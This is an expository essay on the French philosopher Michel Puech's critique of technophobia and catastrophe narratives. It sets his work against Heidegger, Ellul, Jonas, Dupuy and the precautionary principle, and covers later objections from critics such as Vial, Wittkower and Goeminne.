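# Michel Puech's Critique of Catastrophe Narratives and Technophobia

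## The case for fearing technology, from Heidegger to the precautionary principle

Michel Puech is a French philosopher who writes about the ethics of everyday technology. He began as a historian of philosophy. Rosemann (1991), in *Michel Puech, Kant et la causalité*, reviewed his early study of how Kant's critical system took shape. He then became a lecturer at the Sorbonne (Paris IV) and gradually moved to the critical study of modernity, technology and sustainability, according to *Michel Puech*, a profile on the French book-review site Nonfiction. He has also taught in engineering and business schools and consulted for firms, according to his profile at The Conversation. His two main books are *Homo Sapiens Technologicus* (2008), which joins a philosophy of technology to a philosophy of wisdom, and *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016). Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude-Vincent (2018),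 in their survey of the French field, *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, count him among those who ask what a flourishing human life could be in a technological environment.

Puech defines his position largely by rejecting two kinds of writing. Technophobic discourse treats technology itself, rather than particular devices or uses, as a threat to humanity. Catastrophe narratives present technology as heading for disaster and make that disaster the main reason to think or act. The two often appear together, but most of the major authors in this tradition adopt only one. Their arguments are better than these labels suggest.

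### Heidegger and the world as stock

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger starts from the undisputed definition of technology as a means to human ends. He accepts this definition as correct but thinks it doesn't go deep enough. He argues that technology is a way of "revealing", meaning a way that things come to count for people as one sort of thing rather than another.

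Heidegger argues largely through examples. An old windmill turns in the wind without storing its energy, while modern industry treats a tract of land as a coal district and the soil as a mineral deposit. A hydroelectric plant turns the Rhine into a supplier of water pressure, which the old wooden bridge across it did not do. Even as part of the landscape, he says, the river is there for the tour groups that the vacation industry sends to look at it. He calls things treated this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept available for further use. He thinks people come close to being treated this way too, and points to talk of "human resources" and to a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now serves the demand for paper, whether he knows it or not.

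Heidegger uses the name *Gestell* ("Enframing") for the way of revealing that turns everything into stock. He concludes that "human activity can never directly counter this danger." People do the ordering, he concedes, but they do not choose how reality shows itself to them before they act. In his example, Plato did not cause reality to appear in the light of Ideas but responded to its appearing that way. A decision to bring technology under control would also treat it once more as an instrument to master, which is the attitude in question. To take a present-day example that is not Heidegger's own, a government that protects a forest because it stores carbon still treats the trees as stock.

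Heidegger's view is not quite fatalism, because he denies that Enframing is a fate that compels. He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work. Reflection may prepare another relation to things, and art may help, though he says that no one can tell whether it will. He does not predict a disaster either. He writes that the threat does not come first from lethal machines, because it has already reached human beings in their essence. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, reads the essay as saying that modern technology's way of disclosing the world keeps people from encountering what they are. A peaceful world with clean power and no accidents could therefore be in just as much danger. This makes the claim hard to test, since no safety record could count against it.

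### Ellul and the autonomy of technique

Jacques Ellul, who taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, reached a similarly bleak view through a more sociological analysis. He used "technique" to mean the search for the most efficient means in every field, which includes city planning, propaganda and vocational guidance as well as machines. In his 1954 book, translated into English as *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) lists six characteristics of modern technique, with autonomy last because the other five lead up to it.

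Ellul's first step is automatism. Once people can measure which method works best, the choice is effectively made. Technique also augments itself, since each improvement makes more possible. It forms a single whole, so nobody can keep the good uses and discard the bad. Ellul traces the fourth step, the linking of techniques, through history. In his account, industrial cities required planning, and then mass amusements to make them bearable. Mass production required organised distribution, which required a systematic organisation of labour. Only a strong and efficient state could coordinate all this, and it needed propaganda and education to win people's assent. Because each technique made the next one necessary, Ellul infers that no one can modify a part without modifying the whole.

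Technique then becomes universal, because war and commerce carried the same procedures, with their requirements, to every country. To receive large oil tankers at Lavéra, on the Mediterranean coast, French engineers had to accept the channel depth, docks and reservoirs that international shipping required. Ellul concludes from this that technique is autonomous in the strong sense. In the central passage, which Hottois quotes in *La technoscience*, technique is independent of economics and politics, drives changes in both, and is beyond moral judgement. Human beings play a less and less active part in it.

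In his last chapter, Ellul argues against the obvious reply that people built the system and can therefore govern it. He says moral or spiritual renewal would not affect technical development, and engineers' technical remedies would only add more technique. New goals for society would become technical too, because experts would have to define human needs in measurable terms before the system could serve them. Ellul thinks it is vanity to suppose that anyone can check or guide the result.

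This is the most powerful part of Ellul's case and also the most suspect, because he has classed every possible remedy in advance as either futile or technical. The main objection, Hottois reports, comes from social philosophers influenced by the Frankfurt School and from sociologists of technology. They argue that people always intend and plan technical development, and that believing it is autonomous shields the minority who profit from it. Ellul dismissed such social theories as further examples of technical rationality. He did not retreat from his thesis, and in *The Technological System* (1977) he moved autonomy from the end of the list of characteristics to the beginning.

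Hottois, a Belgian philosopher, classes both Ellul and Heidegger as technophobic. Others, most prominently the philosopher Luc Ferry, have gone further and used Heidegger's membership of the Nazi party to discredit critics of technology generally. Flipo (2014), in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*, objects to these associations. He argues that critics of technology borrow Heidegger's concepts because they find them useful, and that few follow Heidegger into a purely poetic thinking without political prospects. They also do not condemn technique in itself. The sociologist Alain Gras, for instance, criticises the nineteenth-century choice of "the power of fire" because other technical paths were open.

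Flipo cites Ellul's 1977 book to show that the technical system is a recent invention and that its autonomy was brought about by people who worship technology, not by a superhuman cause. One of Flipo's arguments about Heidegger is weak because it relies on the word "technology" in the English title, which is a translator's choice; the German word is *Technik*. But the examples of the windmill and the wooden bridge support Flipo well enough, since they show that Heidegger does not object to every tool. Flipo's correction matters for any critique like Puech's because refuting Heidegger would not refute Ellul's account of linked techniques.

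### Jonas and fear as a duty

Hans Jonas studied with Heidegger but wanted an ethics that could guide action. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people should act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of genuinely human life on earth. The difficulty is motivating people to do this, since it is hard to feel anything for the people of the distant future, whom nobody has met.

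Jonas's answer is the heuristics of fear. People should deliberately imagine the worst long-term outcome of their actions, because the prospect of losing something shows them what they must protect. Gillouard (2020), in *L’éthique en temps de catastrophe*, shows that this fear has little in common with panic. Jonas calls it "our own work", a willingness to let the fate of later generations affect us. Much of the motivation then comes from guilt, as people picture their descendants as their victims and feel remorse in advance.

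Jonas adds a rule for decisions, since forecasts will conflict and anyone can choose to believe the mildest. When one possible outcome is the end of humanity, he gives the bad forecast priority over the good and tells the person deciding to treat that outcome as certain, even though it remains open to doubt. His reason is that no one has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. The rule is much less helpful when giving up a technology could also end in catastrophe, because it then rules out both keeping the technology and giving it up.

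Jonas rejected any premature claim that disaster was inevitable and held that humanity could regain control of its technical power. Gillouard thinks the weak point in his argument is psychological, because the fear Jonas appeals to moves only people who already accept a duty to future generations and so cannot create that concern.

### Dupuy's paradox

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher trained as an engineer, took up that problem in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002). He thinks people often know enough about a coming disaster but still do not believe it will happen. He draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson's remark that the First World War had seemed to him both probable and impossible until the day it broke out. Dupuy therefore proposes an enlightened catastrophism, in which people treat the future catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it.

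The proposal leads to a paradox, because a warning that succeeds turns out to be false. Suppose a prophet announces that a flood will destroy the city. If everybody listens and builds a dyke, the city survives and the prophecy was wrong. The prophecy comes true only if people ignore it, and then it has done no good. The natural solution is to make the warning conditional, so that the flood will come unless the citizens act. But then the flood is only one possibility among several, and according to Dupuy, mere possibilities do not persuade people.

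Dupuy blames the ordinary picture of time, which he calls the time of history. In it, present actions cause what happens, and the future would have been different if people had acted differently. He contrasts it with a "time of the project", in which people's actions still cause the future, but they reason as if that future were fixed and would have been the same had they acted otherwise. He found this attitude in French economic planning. Gillouard reports that the planners looked for an image of the future attractive enough to be desirable and credible enough to set off the actions that would make it real.

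Let *p* be the announced future and *F(p)* the future that results once people respond to the announcement. A planner needs an announcement for which *F(p) = p*. A growth target can meet this condition, because firms that believe in growth invest and so produce it. An announcement of disaster does not meet it, because people who believe the announcement prevent the disaster. Announcing that there will be no disaster also fails if it makes people careless.

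Dupuy solves this by adding a qualification: announcing the catastrophe prompts the actions that prevent it, barring an accident. He took the idea from the theory of nuclear deterrence, where the threat restrained both sides partly because neither could rule out a war by mistake. The accident remains part of the fixed future, but constant vigilance keeps postponing it. Dupuy calls a catastrophe of this kind an "unlikely fatality".

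Gillouard raises two objections. First, the scheme suits sudden accidents such as a nuclear explosion, but climate change results from what people do every day. Second, if vigilance can postpone the disaster indefinitely, then a future without it is possible, and Dupuy's scheme was meant to remove such alternatives. Dupuy says that disaster and its absence are superposed in a single future, not on separate branches. It is hard to see how a frightened citizen could use that distinction. The psychological proposal that people do more when they think disaster is certain may survive the failure of the metaphysics, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

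Jonas and Dupuy use fear, or the thought of certain disaster, as a method. Both take the danger to be real, but neither offers a forecast in the usual sense. Heidegger neither uses fear as a method nor forecasts disaster. Ellul comes nearest to prediction, since he wrote that technique would destroy all traditional cultures before anyone found a way to adapt them, but the disaster he describes is the system's success, not its breakdown. Outright predictions of breakdown come from the French "collapsologists", who wrote after Puech's 2008 book. Gillouard quotes the most exact of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, who in 2019 judged the collapse of globalised society possible from 2020, probable in 2025 and certain around 2030, give or take a few years.

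### Precaution as a rule for governments

The precautionary principle is often grouped with philosophical critiques of technology, but it is a guide to action. In general terms, it holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. France gave it constitutional force in the Environment Charter of 2005. When damage is uncertain given current scientific knowledge but could affect the environment in a serious and irreversible way, Article 5 requires public authorities, within their areas of responsibility, to ensure that the risks are assessed and to adopt provisional and proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

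Jonas appeals to the conscience of anyone whose actions affect the future, and he asks them to treat a doubtful outcome as certain when deciding. Article 5 of the Charter binds public authorities and does not require anyone to be afraid. Officials must investigate the uncertain risk and take provisional measures that they can change as knowledge improves, but they need not imagine the catastrophe as inevitable.

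Dupuy has little faith in instruments of this type. As Zapata Clavería (2018) explains in *Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico*, Dupuy reserves prevention for dangers whose probability is known and precaution for those whose probability nobody can calculate. He argues that experts blur the two when they assign subjective probabilities to events with no observable frequency, which turns precaution into ordinary risk management. He also objects to stricter alternatives, because a demand for zero risk is useless when every option is uncertain, and a rule of avoiding the worst case still treats that case as a mere possibility. He would, however, ask developers for approximate evidence that a product is harmless, and he prefers a false alarm to a missed danger when the potential harm is serious.

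The Charter avoids both the zero-risk and the worst-case rule by requiring "proportionate" measures. This requirement also makes it vulnerable to Dupuy's complaint, because officials cannot fit a measure to a danger without some estimate of its likelihood, and Article 5 applies where scientists cannot yet give a firm estimate.

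## Puech's argument against technophobia and catastrophe, 2008 to 2010

Puech criticizes catastrophe narratives, but his own books acknowledge that things are going wrong. He turned to wisdom in *Homo Sapiens Technologicus* (2008) because he held that technical power had outrun it. *Sapiens* is Latin for "wise", and in his view the technological species still has to earn the name. Ten years later, *Wisdom in the technosphere* (2018) still described "threats of human dereliction" as well as opportunities for flourishing. It also called the technosphere, the whole environment of artifacts and technical systems in which people now live, morally disruptive.

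### How power got ahead of wisdom

In *Le développement durable*, a book on sustainable development whose subtitle means "a future to make yourself", Puech (2010) explains the gap by comparing a horse with a steam engine. A working horse burns plants for energy and fertilises new ones with its droppings, so its work is part of a natural cycle. A steam engine's power is measured in "horsepower", but the engine only burns. Puech thinks industrial societies committed themselves to this logic of combustion without reflection, and that a lag in their institutions and culture has hidden the change from them ever since. He writes that people always have something better to do, and above all something "more urgent", than to question a way of inhabiting the planet that they adopted so fast.

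Some of the authors Puech opposes could have written this harsh diagnosis. He differs from the pessimists in treating the problem as a lag, so a society that has fallen behind its own machines can still catch up. He calls sustainability a third revolution, after agriculture and industry, and wants cycles to replace growth curves as the basic pattern of the economy.

He is at least as hard on technological optimists. He says the builders of nuclear power stations justified them with the idea that their descendants would know how to deal with radioactive waste, which nobody can yet manage or properly store. He finds the same attitude in versions of sustainable development that rely on future inventions to solve energy and climate problems, and he describes this approach as industry correcting its own faults. Its supporters look dynamic because they call for investment in green technology, but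 the investment produces growth immediately, while the solution is promised for later and is meant to let people go on producing and consuming as before.

Puech argues that a sustainable position cannot depend on a bet on future technology. He cites a 1991 study by the Worldwatch Institute, an American environmental research organisation, which concluded that the technical means of building an ecologically sound economy already existed. In 2010, Puech thought this was even truer. He therefore mostly recommends undramatic changes, such as machines that waste less energy, fewer cars, and more compact housing to save on transport and heating.

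Puech probably underrated invention. Solar panels became far cheaper in the decade after he wrote, and investors in future technology contributed a good deal to that. But he objects mainly to waiting, and that objection still holds, because cheap panels cut emissions only where somebody installs them. He says speculation about the future often gives people good reasons for not doing what they can do now. He is criticizing those who expect technology to rescue them. The same criticism would apply to people who expect collapse and conclude that effort is pointless, though he doesn't say so there.

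### Slow catastrophes

Between the two books, Puech published the article *Les catastrophes lentes* ("Slow catastrophes", 2009) in *Le Portique*, a French journal of philosophy and the human sciences that devoted the whole issue to catastrophe. La Vie des idées (2011), an online review, described ten years of growing work on catastrophe by sociologists, anthropologists, historians and philosophers, and suggested that disasters such as the 2004 tsunami and Hurricane Katrina might help explain the growth.

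The idea of a slow catastrophe, in the title of Puech's article, goes against the ordinary sense of "catastrophe". Godin (2008), in *Ouvertures à un concept*, also published in *Le Portique*, treats a catastrophe as the extreme case of risk and accident, the most monstrous kind of event, and asks what follows from defining it as a radical discontinuity. In *Catastrophe*, written for the same issue as Puech's article, the physicist Aurélien Barrau (2009) takes as his main example the Big Bang, an extreme discontinuity. He also reports the view of a collective called Groupe 2040 that catastrophe is a "pure event" and now occupies the place in political discourse that evolution once held. A slow catastrophe, on the plain meaning of the words, has no such moment of rupture, because its damage accumulates and nobody can identify the day it began.

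The title does not define what Puech counts as slow. His 2010 book describes several harms that would qualify, though he does not use the title's phrase for them. Radioactive waste builds up while its producers wait for a remedy. Fuel burning has gone on since the industrial revolution without most people seeing it as a change in how they live. He also mentions ecological catastrophes in Uzbekistan, presumably including that of the Aral Sea, which shrank over decades after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton.

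A warning has a different purpose when disaster is gradual. Dupuy's flood prophet speaks to people who still have time to build a dyke, but people in a gradual disaster are already living through the damage and may be adding to it. Gillouard treats whether the catastrophe lies ahead or is already under way as a central question in judging whether catastrophist thought can move people to act. For a gradual disaster, describing what is happening now and who is causing it is more useful than predicting the end.

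But catastrophists can accept all of this. Dupuy never thought of disaster only as a sudden blow. In a passage quoted in *La passion des catastrophes* (2009), a review of recent French books on catastrophe, he adds to his point about disbelief that once a catastrophe has come, people regard it as part of the normal order of things. He had also compared the ideal of endless economic growth to a slow panic. Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, went further and wrote that people should perhaps most fear a long worsening of present evils, not a great disaster that would end those evils by ending humanity. He expects adaptation to climate change to depend on people's ability to adjust to the worst misery and oppression.

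So the slowness of the damage is not an argument against fear, and may even be an argument for it. A tsunami is frightening in itself, but a gradual loss of soil or species produces no alarming scene, so somebody has to make it vivid. If Puech wants people to notice what they have learned to live with, he needs to get their attention, and an appeal to wisdom attracts little of it.

### Responsibility without guilt

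Puech's alternative depends on his claim that the real cause of ecological catastrophes "from Brazil to Bangladesh" is a powerless and corrupt state, and above all an institutional system that a deeply unequal society sustains. He argues that this situation rests on individual conduct and not on forces outside people's control. In his view, it would insult these peoples to think them incapable of building the kind of democracy that Europeans and North Americans have built. He describes the destruction of the Amazon forest and the ecological damage across the former Soviet empire as failures in how individuals form themselves and form groups.

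The second step is much weaker than the first. Puech lists what prevents people from forming a self of their own, including violence, propaganda, corruption and the neglect of education. Most of these are things the powerful do to the weak. They are external forces in the ordinary sense, and they suggest that a cotton farmer in Soviet Uzbekistan had very little say over the rivers. Puech's argument works better for the people he is addressing, who can choose how to travel and what to buy without fear of the police.

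Puech gives small examples of what he regards as a cultural revolution. Couples used to wonder whether they could afford a second car, and now a couple with two wonder whether, with some effort, they could manage with one. At a red light, the cyclist now looks down on the driver of the big car. Thinking of future generations might mean having few children or none. Puech contrasts this revolution with two other programmes. The first adjusts the economy to take account of ecological costs and otherwise leaves it alone. The second replaces the market economy and the political system that goes with it. He thinks both hinder this revolution, because the first avoids deep change and the second uses the wish for sustainability to serve a political cause.

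He also wants this revolution to have a different mood. Discussing proposals from 2008 for protecting biodiversity, he says people could ask what they might create from whatever they save, and act openly and constructively instead of out of guilt and "imposed asceticism". This is the closest he comes in 2010 to objecting to how others describe the danger. He doesn't mention Jonas, but the two clearly disagree, since Jonas relied on people feeling remorse in advance towards their descendants.

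Puech rejects guilt even though he traces ecological disasters to individual conduct, and someone who accepts that account has every reason to feel guilty. He could reply that responsibility concerns what a person does next, and that remorse is a poor guide to that. He offers no evidence on the empirical question of whether guilt or the prospect of making something leads people to do more. Jonas's defenders largely lack such evidence too.

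### Heidegger and Ellul

Puech mentions neither Heidegger nor Ellul where he sets out this programme in 2010, so any objection to them drawn from it is the reader's inference rather than his own argument. Comparing him with them is still useful because it shows how much he shares with both.

Puech's contrast between the horse and the steam engine closely resembles Heidegger's between the windmill and the coal district. In each pair, the older source of power fits into a natural process and the newer one draws down a store. The two men disagree about the remedy. Puech defines the sustainable as what the environment can bear, meaning the effects of human activity that living systems can absorb, and he extends the idea to raw materials, water and the climate. A follower of Heidegger would object that this still treats nature as stock, though it manages the stock more carefully. The objection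 has some force, because Puech's stated reason is that people need their living environment to live. But he also wants landscapes and living species to matter more than flows of money, and he dismisses better management of natural resources as too shallow a change. Heidegger's defender would have to show that even this concern for landscapes is a way of ordering them for use.

The conflict with Ellul is sharper. Ellul put technique beyond effective human control, while Puech traces even the worst ecological damage to what individuals do. Ellul could object, however, that the "revolution of efficiency" Puech proposes would add to the problem, since efficiency is the core of what Ellul called technique. Puech himself concedes that his proposal remains within the most classical technical logic. He would then have to rely on his cultural revolution, but Ellul had already said that moral renewal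 would leave technical development untouched. To answer that, Puech would need a case in which changed habits redirected a whole technical system, which a household with one car instead of two does not yet provide.

Another French philosopher, Vial (2012), did attack both men by name. In *La structure de la révolution numérique*, his doctoral thesis on the digital revolution, he accuses them of "misotechnie", a hatred of technique. He takes the word from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Séris, who modelled it on "misology", Plato's term for the hatred of reason.

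Vial's better argument against Ellul is historical. He relies on the historian of technology Bertrand Gille, who showed that techniques depend on one another in every period. Making cast iron already requires mining, fuel, a furnace and bellows, and around 1850 metalworking, steam and coal matured together into a single system. If so, Ellul was wrong to present the technical system as peculiar to the modern world. But this weakens Ellul's case less than Vial supposes, because Gille's systems also impose themselves once they are mature and last until new inventions bring them to a standstill. Gille's history therefore leaves open how far anyone can steer them.

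Vial's other charge is that Ellul treats technique as a person with a will of its own. He quotes a passage in which Ellul says that technique "hides itself" behind a play of appearances. Ellul adds in brackets that no deliberate will is at work and that this is no anthropomorphism, but Vial takes the denial as further proof. That is unfair, because on this method nothing Ellul wrote could clear him. The thesis that technique is autonomous requires only constraints that nobody intends and that individuals can't escape by deciding to, like those on drivers in a traffic jam. Vial also explains the whole tradition as an expression of anxiety about losing control of industrial society. Even if he is right about the motive, the loss of control may be real.

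Puech does not share the ordinary enthusiasm for technology found in Vial's alternative. Vial praises industrial design as a new culture that puts human beings back at the centre of production. His models are Apple's products and the public bicycles of Paris, and he accepts Steve Jobs's claim about putting poetry into factory-made things. Puech would presumably approve of the bicycles, but he had mocked the "bling-bling green" of advertising two years earlier. He had also asked people to buy less, which manufacturers' designers are unlikely to recommend.

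### Precaution

Puech does not discuss the precautionary principle in this part of the 2010 book either, and what he says there is only partly in line with it. His refusal to bet on future technology is close to the spirit of precaution. Someone who took that position on nuclear power in the 1960s would have asked, like a cautious regulator, for a way to store the waste before building the reactors.

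Puech distrusts institutions and expects little from the public authorities on which the French Environment Charter relies. He says they have an extraordinary capacity to commission competent studies and then carry out a "symbolic 1%" of them. He argues that people should not wait for the state to sell petrol at an officially calculated ecological price, with 99.9 per cent tax, before they stop wasting it. He wants initiatives to come from below, though he accepts that local groups can later recruit institutions to support what they have started.

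Slow catastrophes give a defender of precaution the best answer to this. In *Catastrophes au ralenti*, Erne-Heintz gives diffuse pollution and "cocktail effects" (the combined action of several substances) as examples of slow-motion disasters, and points out that the data are too incomplete to settle what level of risk is right. A household can decide on its own to drive less, but it cannot find out which mixture of chemicals in its tap water is harmful, or make a factory upstream stop releasing them while scientists investigate.

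## Why he thinks ordinary users lose power, and what critics reply, 2012 to 2018

From 2012 onwards, Puech wrote mainly about the power ordinary people have. He thinks they overlook it because it lies in things too ordinary for most philosophers to discuss. In *Ordinary Technoethics*, Puech (2013) proposed an ethics of technology that starts from how people use their devices instead of deriving rules from general principles. It concerns micro-actions, which are small everyday choices about a device or service, such as taking the empty stairs beside a crowded escalator or closing a laptop when somebody speaks.

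In this work, Puech states some of the steps in an argument that catastrophe narratives disempower ordinary people, but he never sets out the argument as a whole.

1. Some writers trace the harm to a total system that shapes society from above. Puech says this of his opponents. In a later chapter, *Attachment to Things, Artifacts, Devices, Commodities* (2020), he complains of social scientists who still rely on "top-down" determinism and of technophobic philosophers who think capitalists manipulate consumers.
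2. If the system is the cause, the remedy falls to states or experts, or to nobody. Puech does not state this step. Ellul, who thought nobody could steer technique, would fit it.
3. Daily choices then look pointless, and people stop treating them as choices. Puech says that people fail to notice they are acting as moral agents, but he does not blame catastrophe narratives for it.
4. Yet these choices keep the large systems going. Puech states this outright: "These micro-actions supply the energy for Leviathans and Moguls."
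5. Anyone who tells the catastrophe narrative therefore hides a real lever from the people who hold it. Puech states the positive half, that users can shape the "technostructure" from the bottom. The accusation is an inference.

The weak point in Puech's argument is his claim that the catastrophe narrative makes people passive, because he also gives two other explanations for their passivity. In *Ordinary Technoethics* he attributes it to familiarity, since people no longer see the fridge or the phone as something they decide about. In the later chapter he adds that people avoid examining their attachment to cars, phones and clothes because doing so might oblige them to make inconvenient changes to how they live. Somebody who had never heard of Ellul or Jonas could leave the television on standby for either reason. To show that the narrative causes passivity, Puech would need evidence that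 people who hear the catastrophists' warnings give up more often than people who don't.

Puech has a better case against contempt for everyday life. He traces it to Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), where, on his reading, living authentically requires leaving behind ordinary absorption in things. In his 2016 book, Puech called Heidegger's philosophy "gloomy destiny tales", a phrase that Loeve and colleagues quote. A philosopher who thinks nothing important happens in everyday life will not look there for responsible action. But Jonas and Dupuy warned of catastrophe without despising everyday life, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

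### From a phone contract to a corporation

Puech deliberately chooses small examples. Someone buying a phone can choose between paying as they go and an unlimited subscription with a new handset every year, and between a smartphone and a phone that only calls and texts. Puech wants them to weigh price and prestige, but also the effects of being permanently reachable, informed and spammed. He thinks such choices confirm or weaken economic trends. In his account, air conditioning and appliances on standby are part of an exploitation of natural resources that ends in the oppression of people somewhere. He holds each buyer responsible only for the values they put into practice, not for the turmoil of the world economy.

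Puech moves too quickly from the fact that a phone company depends on its customers to the claim that any one of them has leverage over it. Philosophers who defend ethical shopping have an argument that would help him. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in batches of a hundred. Most shoppers who give up a chicken change nothing, but about one in a hundred causes the shop to order one batch fewer, so on average, giving up one chicken means one fewer chicken ordered. The argument works reasonably well for food and electricity, where each purchase adds to a total.

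It works less well where people's choices depend on each other. Puech's 2008 book cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how individual motives add up to large social patterns. In Schelling's best-known model, which is awkward for Puech, households with only a mild preference about their neighbours can produce, through their own small choices, a sharply segregated town that few of them wanted, and no single household can undo the result by moving.

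Puech's second remedy is reappropriation, in which people take back skills and responsibilities they had handed over to institutions, experts or machines. He says people should not delegate time, health, education or responsibility for the environment, and he thinks they have delegated ethics too. He describes academic ethics as a pyramid, with metaethics at the top as the study of how ethics is possible. Below it, normative ethics sets rules, and applied ethics derives rules for medicine or business from them. In his experience as a corporate consultant, the result is an ethical charter that employees pin to the wall with a sigh.

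Following the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, Puech treats ethics as a practical skill that people pick up as they do their mother tongue, without applying grammar rules. Writing an email involves judging whether a call would be kinder, when to send the message and how long to make it, and nobody learned this from moral lectures. He concludes that change will come from users rather than from "World Summits" or imposed restrictions. He cites in support research by the innovation economist Eric von Hippel on products that users themselves invent or improve.

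The email example shows that people can learn good judgement without experts, but not that they can manage without summits. In the mid-1970s many Americans stopped buying aerosol cans after chemists warned that the propellants were destroying the ozone layer. This was a micro-action in Puech's sense. But the same chemicals were also in refrigerators and industrial solvents, and phasing them out worldwide took an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

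### Three kinds of power

*The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016) gives the argument a more general basis. Puech distinguishes three kinds of power. Technology provides power to modify the outer world and is the method people try first. Politics and domination concern power over other people, which he calls an enduring obsession. Power over oneself belongs to ethics and wisdom, and he thinks philosophers of technology have neglected it.

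The distinction explains why he can call users powerful even though they can't command a corporation. But it also leaves "power" ambiguous. A woman who learns to control her habit of checking messages at dinner gains power over herself without taking any from the phone's manufacturer. Her self-control would affect the manufacturer only if something turned it into power over the company.

In 2008 Puech wrote that power also works from the bottom up when individuals withdraw their consent, and he placed himself in the American tradition of civil disobedience. But that tradition's best-known successes needed more than individual withdrawal. For over a year from December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the segregated city buses. Each had to decide every morning to walk or find a lift, which took a lot of self-command. They also had lawyers who took the city to court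 and an organisation that ran car pools, and the city desegregated the buses only when the courts ordered it.

### Facebook and the advice never to connect

Puech treats Facebook as the perfect case study for his method. He has little sympathy for complaints about privacy from people who open their lives to a company that sells advertising as widely as to their friends. He is more concerned about the time Facebook takes, and cites Seneca's advice to reclaim one's own time. He also objects to the obsession with status, measured by the number of "friends", and to a private company enclosing the centre of what had been a digital commons, which he considers the worst threat to the Internet's independence.

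After this indictment he asks for "no crusade against Facebook" and no demonstration that it is evil. His advice is "just don't connect, ever."

Someone who never connects to Facebook has rejected it, whatever they call it. This does not make Puech a technophobe by his own standard, since he gives reasons against one type of site, and the same article praises email and recommends Skype as a substitute for some journeys. He renounces campaigning against Facebook, but even that is doubtful, because his published attack on its "snobbery" and "bullying" is already a small campaign. The attack probably did more than his absence from the site, since a company that loses a user silently does not learn why.

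Staying off Facebook proved a poor way to influence the company. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in October 2012 and three billion in 2023. People who stayed away kept their time, which may have been reason enough, but they didn't slow its growth. A social network is worth joining because other people are on it, so one abstainer barely affects the company and may lose touch with a whole circle of acquaintances.

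The American philosopher Dylan Wittkower describes this burden in *Privacy as Care* (2020), though he doesn't discuss Puech. He imagines a man who turns to friends on Facebook for support as he travels home to bury his father, and so reveals that his house is empty. Wittkower thinks the platform should be designed so that the man need not stop to calculate the risk. He replies to researchers who had explained users' resignation as "learned helplessness" that the imbalance of power exists outside the user's mind: the company sets the terms alone, nobody can negotiate them, and no relevant competitor offers better ones.

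If Wittkower is right, users who say they have little power are correct, and they did not need a pessimistic philosopher to persuade them. Puech can still reply that the mourner could telephone his friends. That is a fair answer for one person on one occasion, but it does not change the platform's terms for everyone else.

### What he borrows from the critics

Puech takes two of his main ideas from critics of modern technology. He takes the "vernacular" from Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born critic of industrial institutions. The term covers the homemade and non-commercial things and skills that people manage without professionals. His idea of "focal" practices comes from the American philosopher Albert Borgmann and refers to activities, such as cooking a real dinner, that gather people and values around them.

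Puech extends both ideas to digital devices, which Illich would have resisted. Diane Michelfelder, in her chapter of the same 2020 book, quotes Illich's 1982 warning that electronic devices can force people to communicate "on the terms of the machines." Puech considers composing an email a vernacular skill, but Illich could as easily have seen it as people adapting to the machine. Borgmann was more accommodating. He endorsed the 2016 book and wrote that Puech gave the culture of technology the moral guidance it needed.

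Puech's own language can be as dark as that of the catastrophe narratives he criticizes. In *Ordinary Technoethics*, he writes that people who don't see themselves as moral agents "carry on eating out the planet, burning it up". But he says that "we" are doing this, at meals and in cars, where Ellul would have written about technique. He therefore objects less to gloom than to accounts that leave readers with nothing to do.

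Puech is less fair to his opponents when he turns to psychology. In the 2020 chapter, he borrows from attachment theory, which describes how children depend on a caregiver as a secure base from which to explore. He argues that adults form comparable bonds with familiar objects, and he lists technophobia, "benign and severe", among the symptoms of difficulty in forming new ones. This repeats Vial's mistake of explaining a philosophy by its author's anxieties, since a person may distrust a new device because of its terms of service as well as out of insecurity.

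### Non-confrontation and politics

In *A Non-confrontational Art of Living in the Technosphere and Infosphere*, Puech (2015) turned the advice about Facebook into a general principle. Drawing on Buddhism, he recommended that people change or leave a harmful practice without fighting it. For positive reasons such as sustainability, they would select, adapt and reappropriate the technologies they use instead of giving in to them or attacking them. He hoped this would change technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects to guide decisions about it. In his account, it had gone through periods of political critique and ethical assessment, and "existential awareness" would come next.

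Critics had already questioned Puech's attitude to politics in a symposium on *Homo Sapiens Technologicus* (2008) in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Goeminne (2013) asked in the subtitle of *Experimentation in Technological Wisdom* whether "the political" can be kept off the practice ground. Puech had given him reason to ask, since the 2008 book has a section on the obsolescence of politics and *Ordinary Technoethics* ends by calling for a shift "from the political to the ethical". Puech is unusual in this even among his French colleagues, whose ethical concerns are never separate from political issues, according to Loeve et al.

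Puech's own examples suggest that the answer to Goeminne's question is no. He recommends walking to the grocer's, which is possible where planners have allowed a grocer within walking distance. He cites organic food as a success for users, but buyers can trust the label only because public law defines it. By 2020 his position had shifted a little, and he wrote of the "ethical and finally political importance" of ordinary behaviour. He now included politics as a consequence of what people do at home, though not yet as a condition of it.

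Another contributor to the symposium, probably Bregham Dalgliesh, who later published a book on Michel Foucault, objected that Puech has in mind a liberal, self-sufficient individual. He took the book's silence about gender as a sign that this individual is male. Puech had drawn on Foucault's studies of how the ancients trained and governed themselves. The critic replied that Foucault's subjects do this within relations of power that constrain them on all sides, and that Puech had adopted the exercises without those constraints. He also thought that American self-reliance, which made sense where there was hardly any state, now serves a neoliberal politics of radical individualism.

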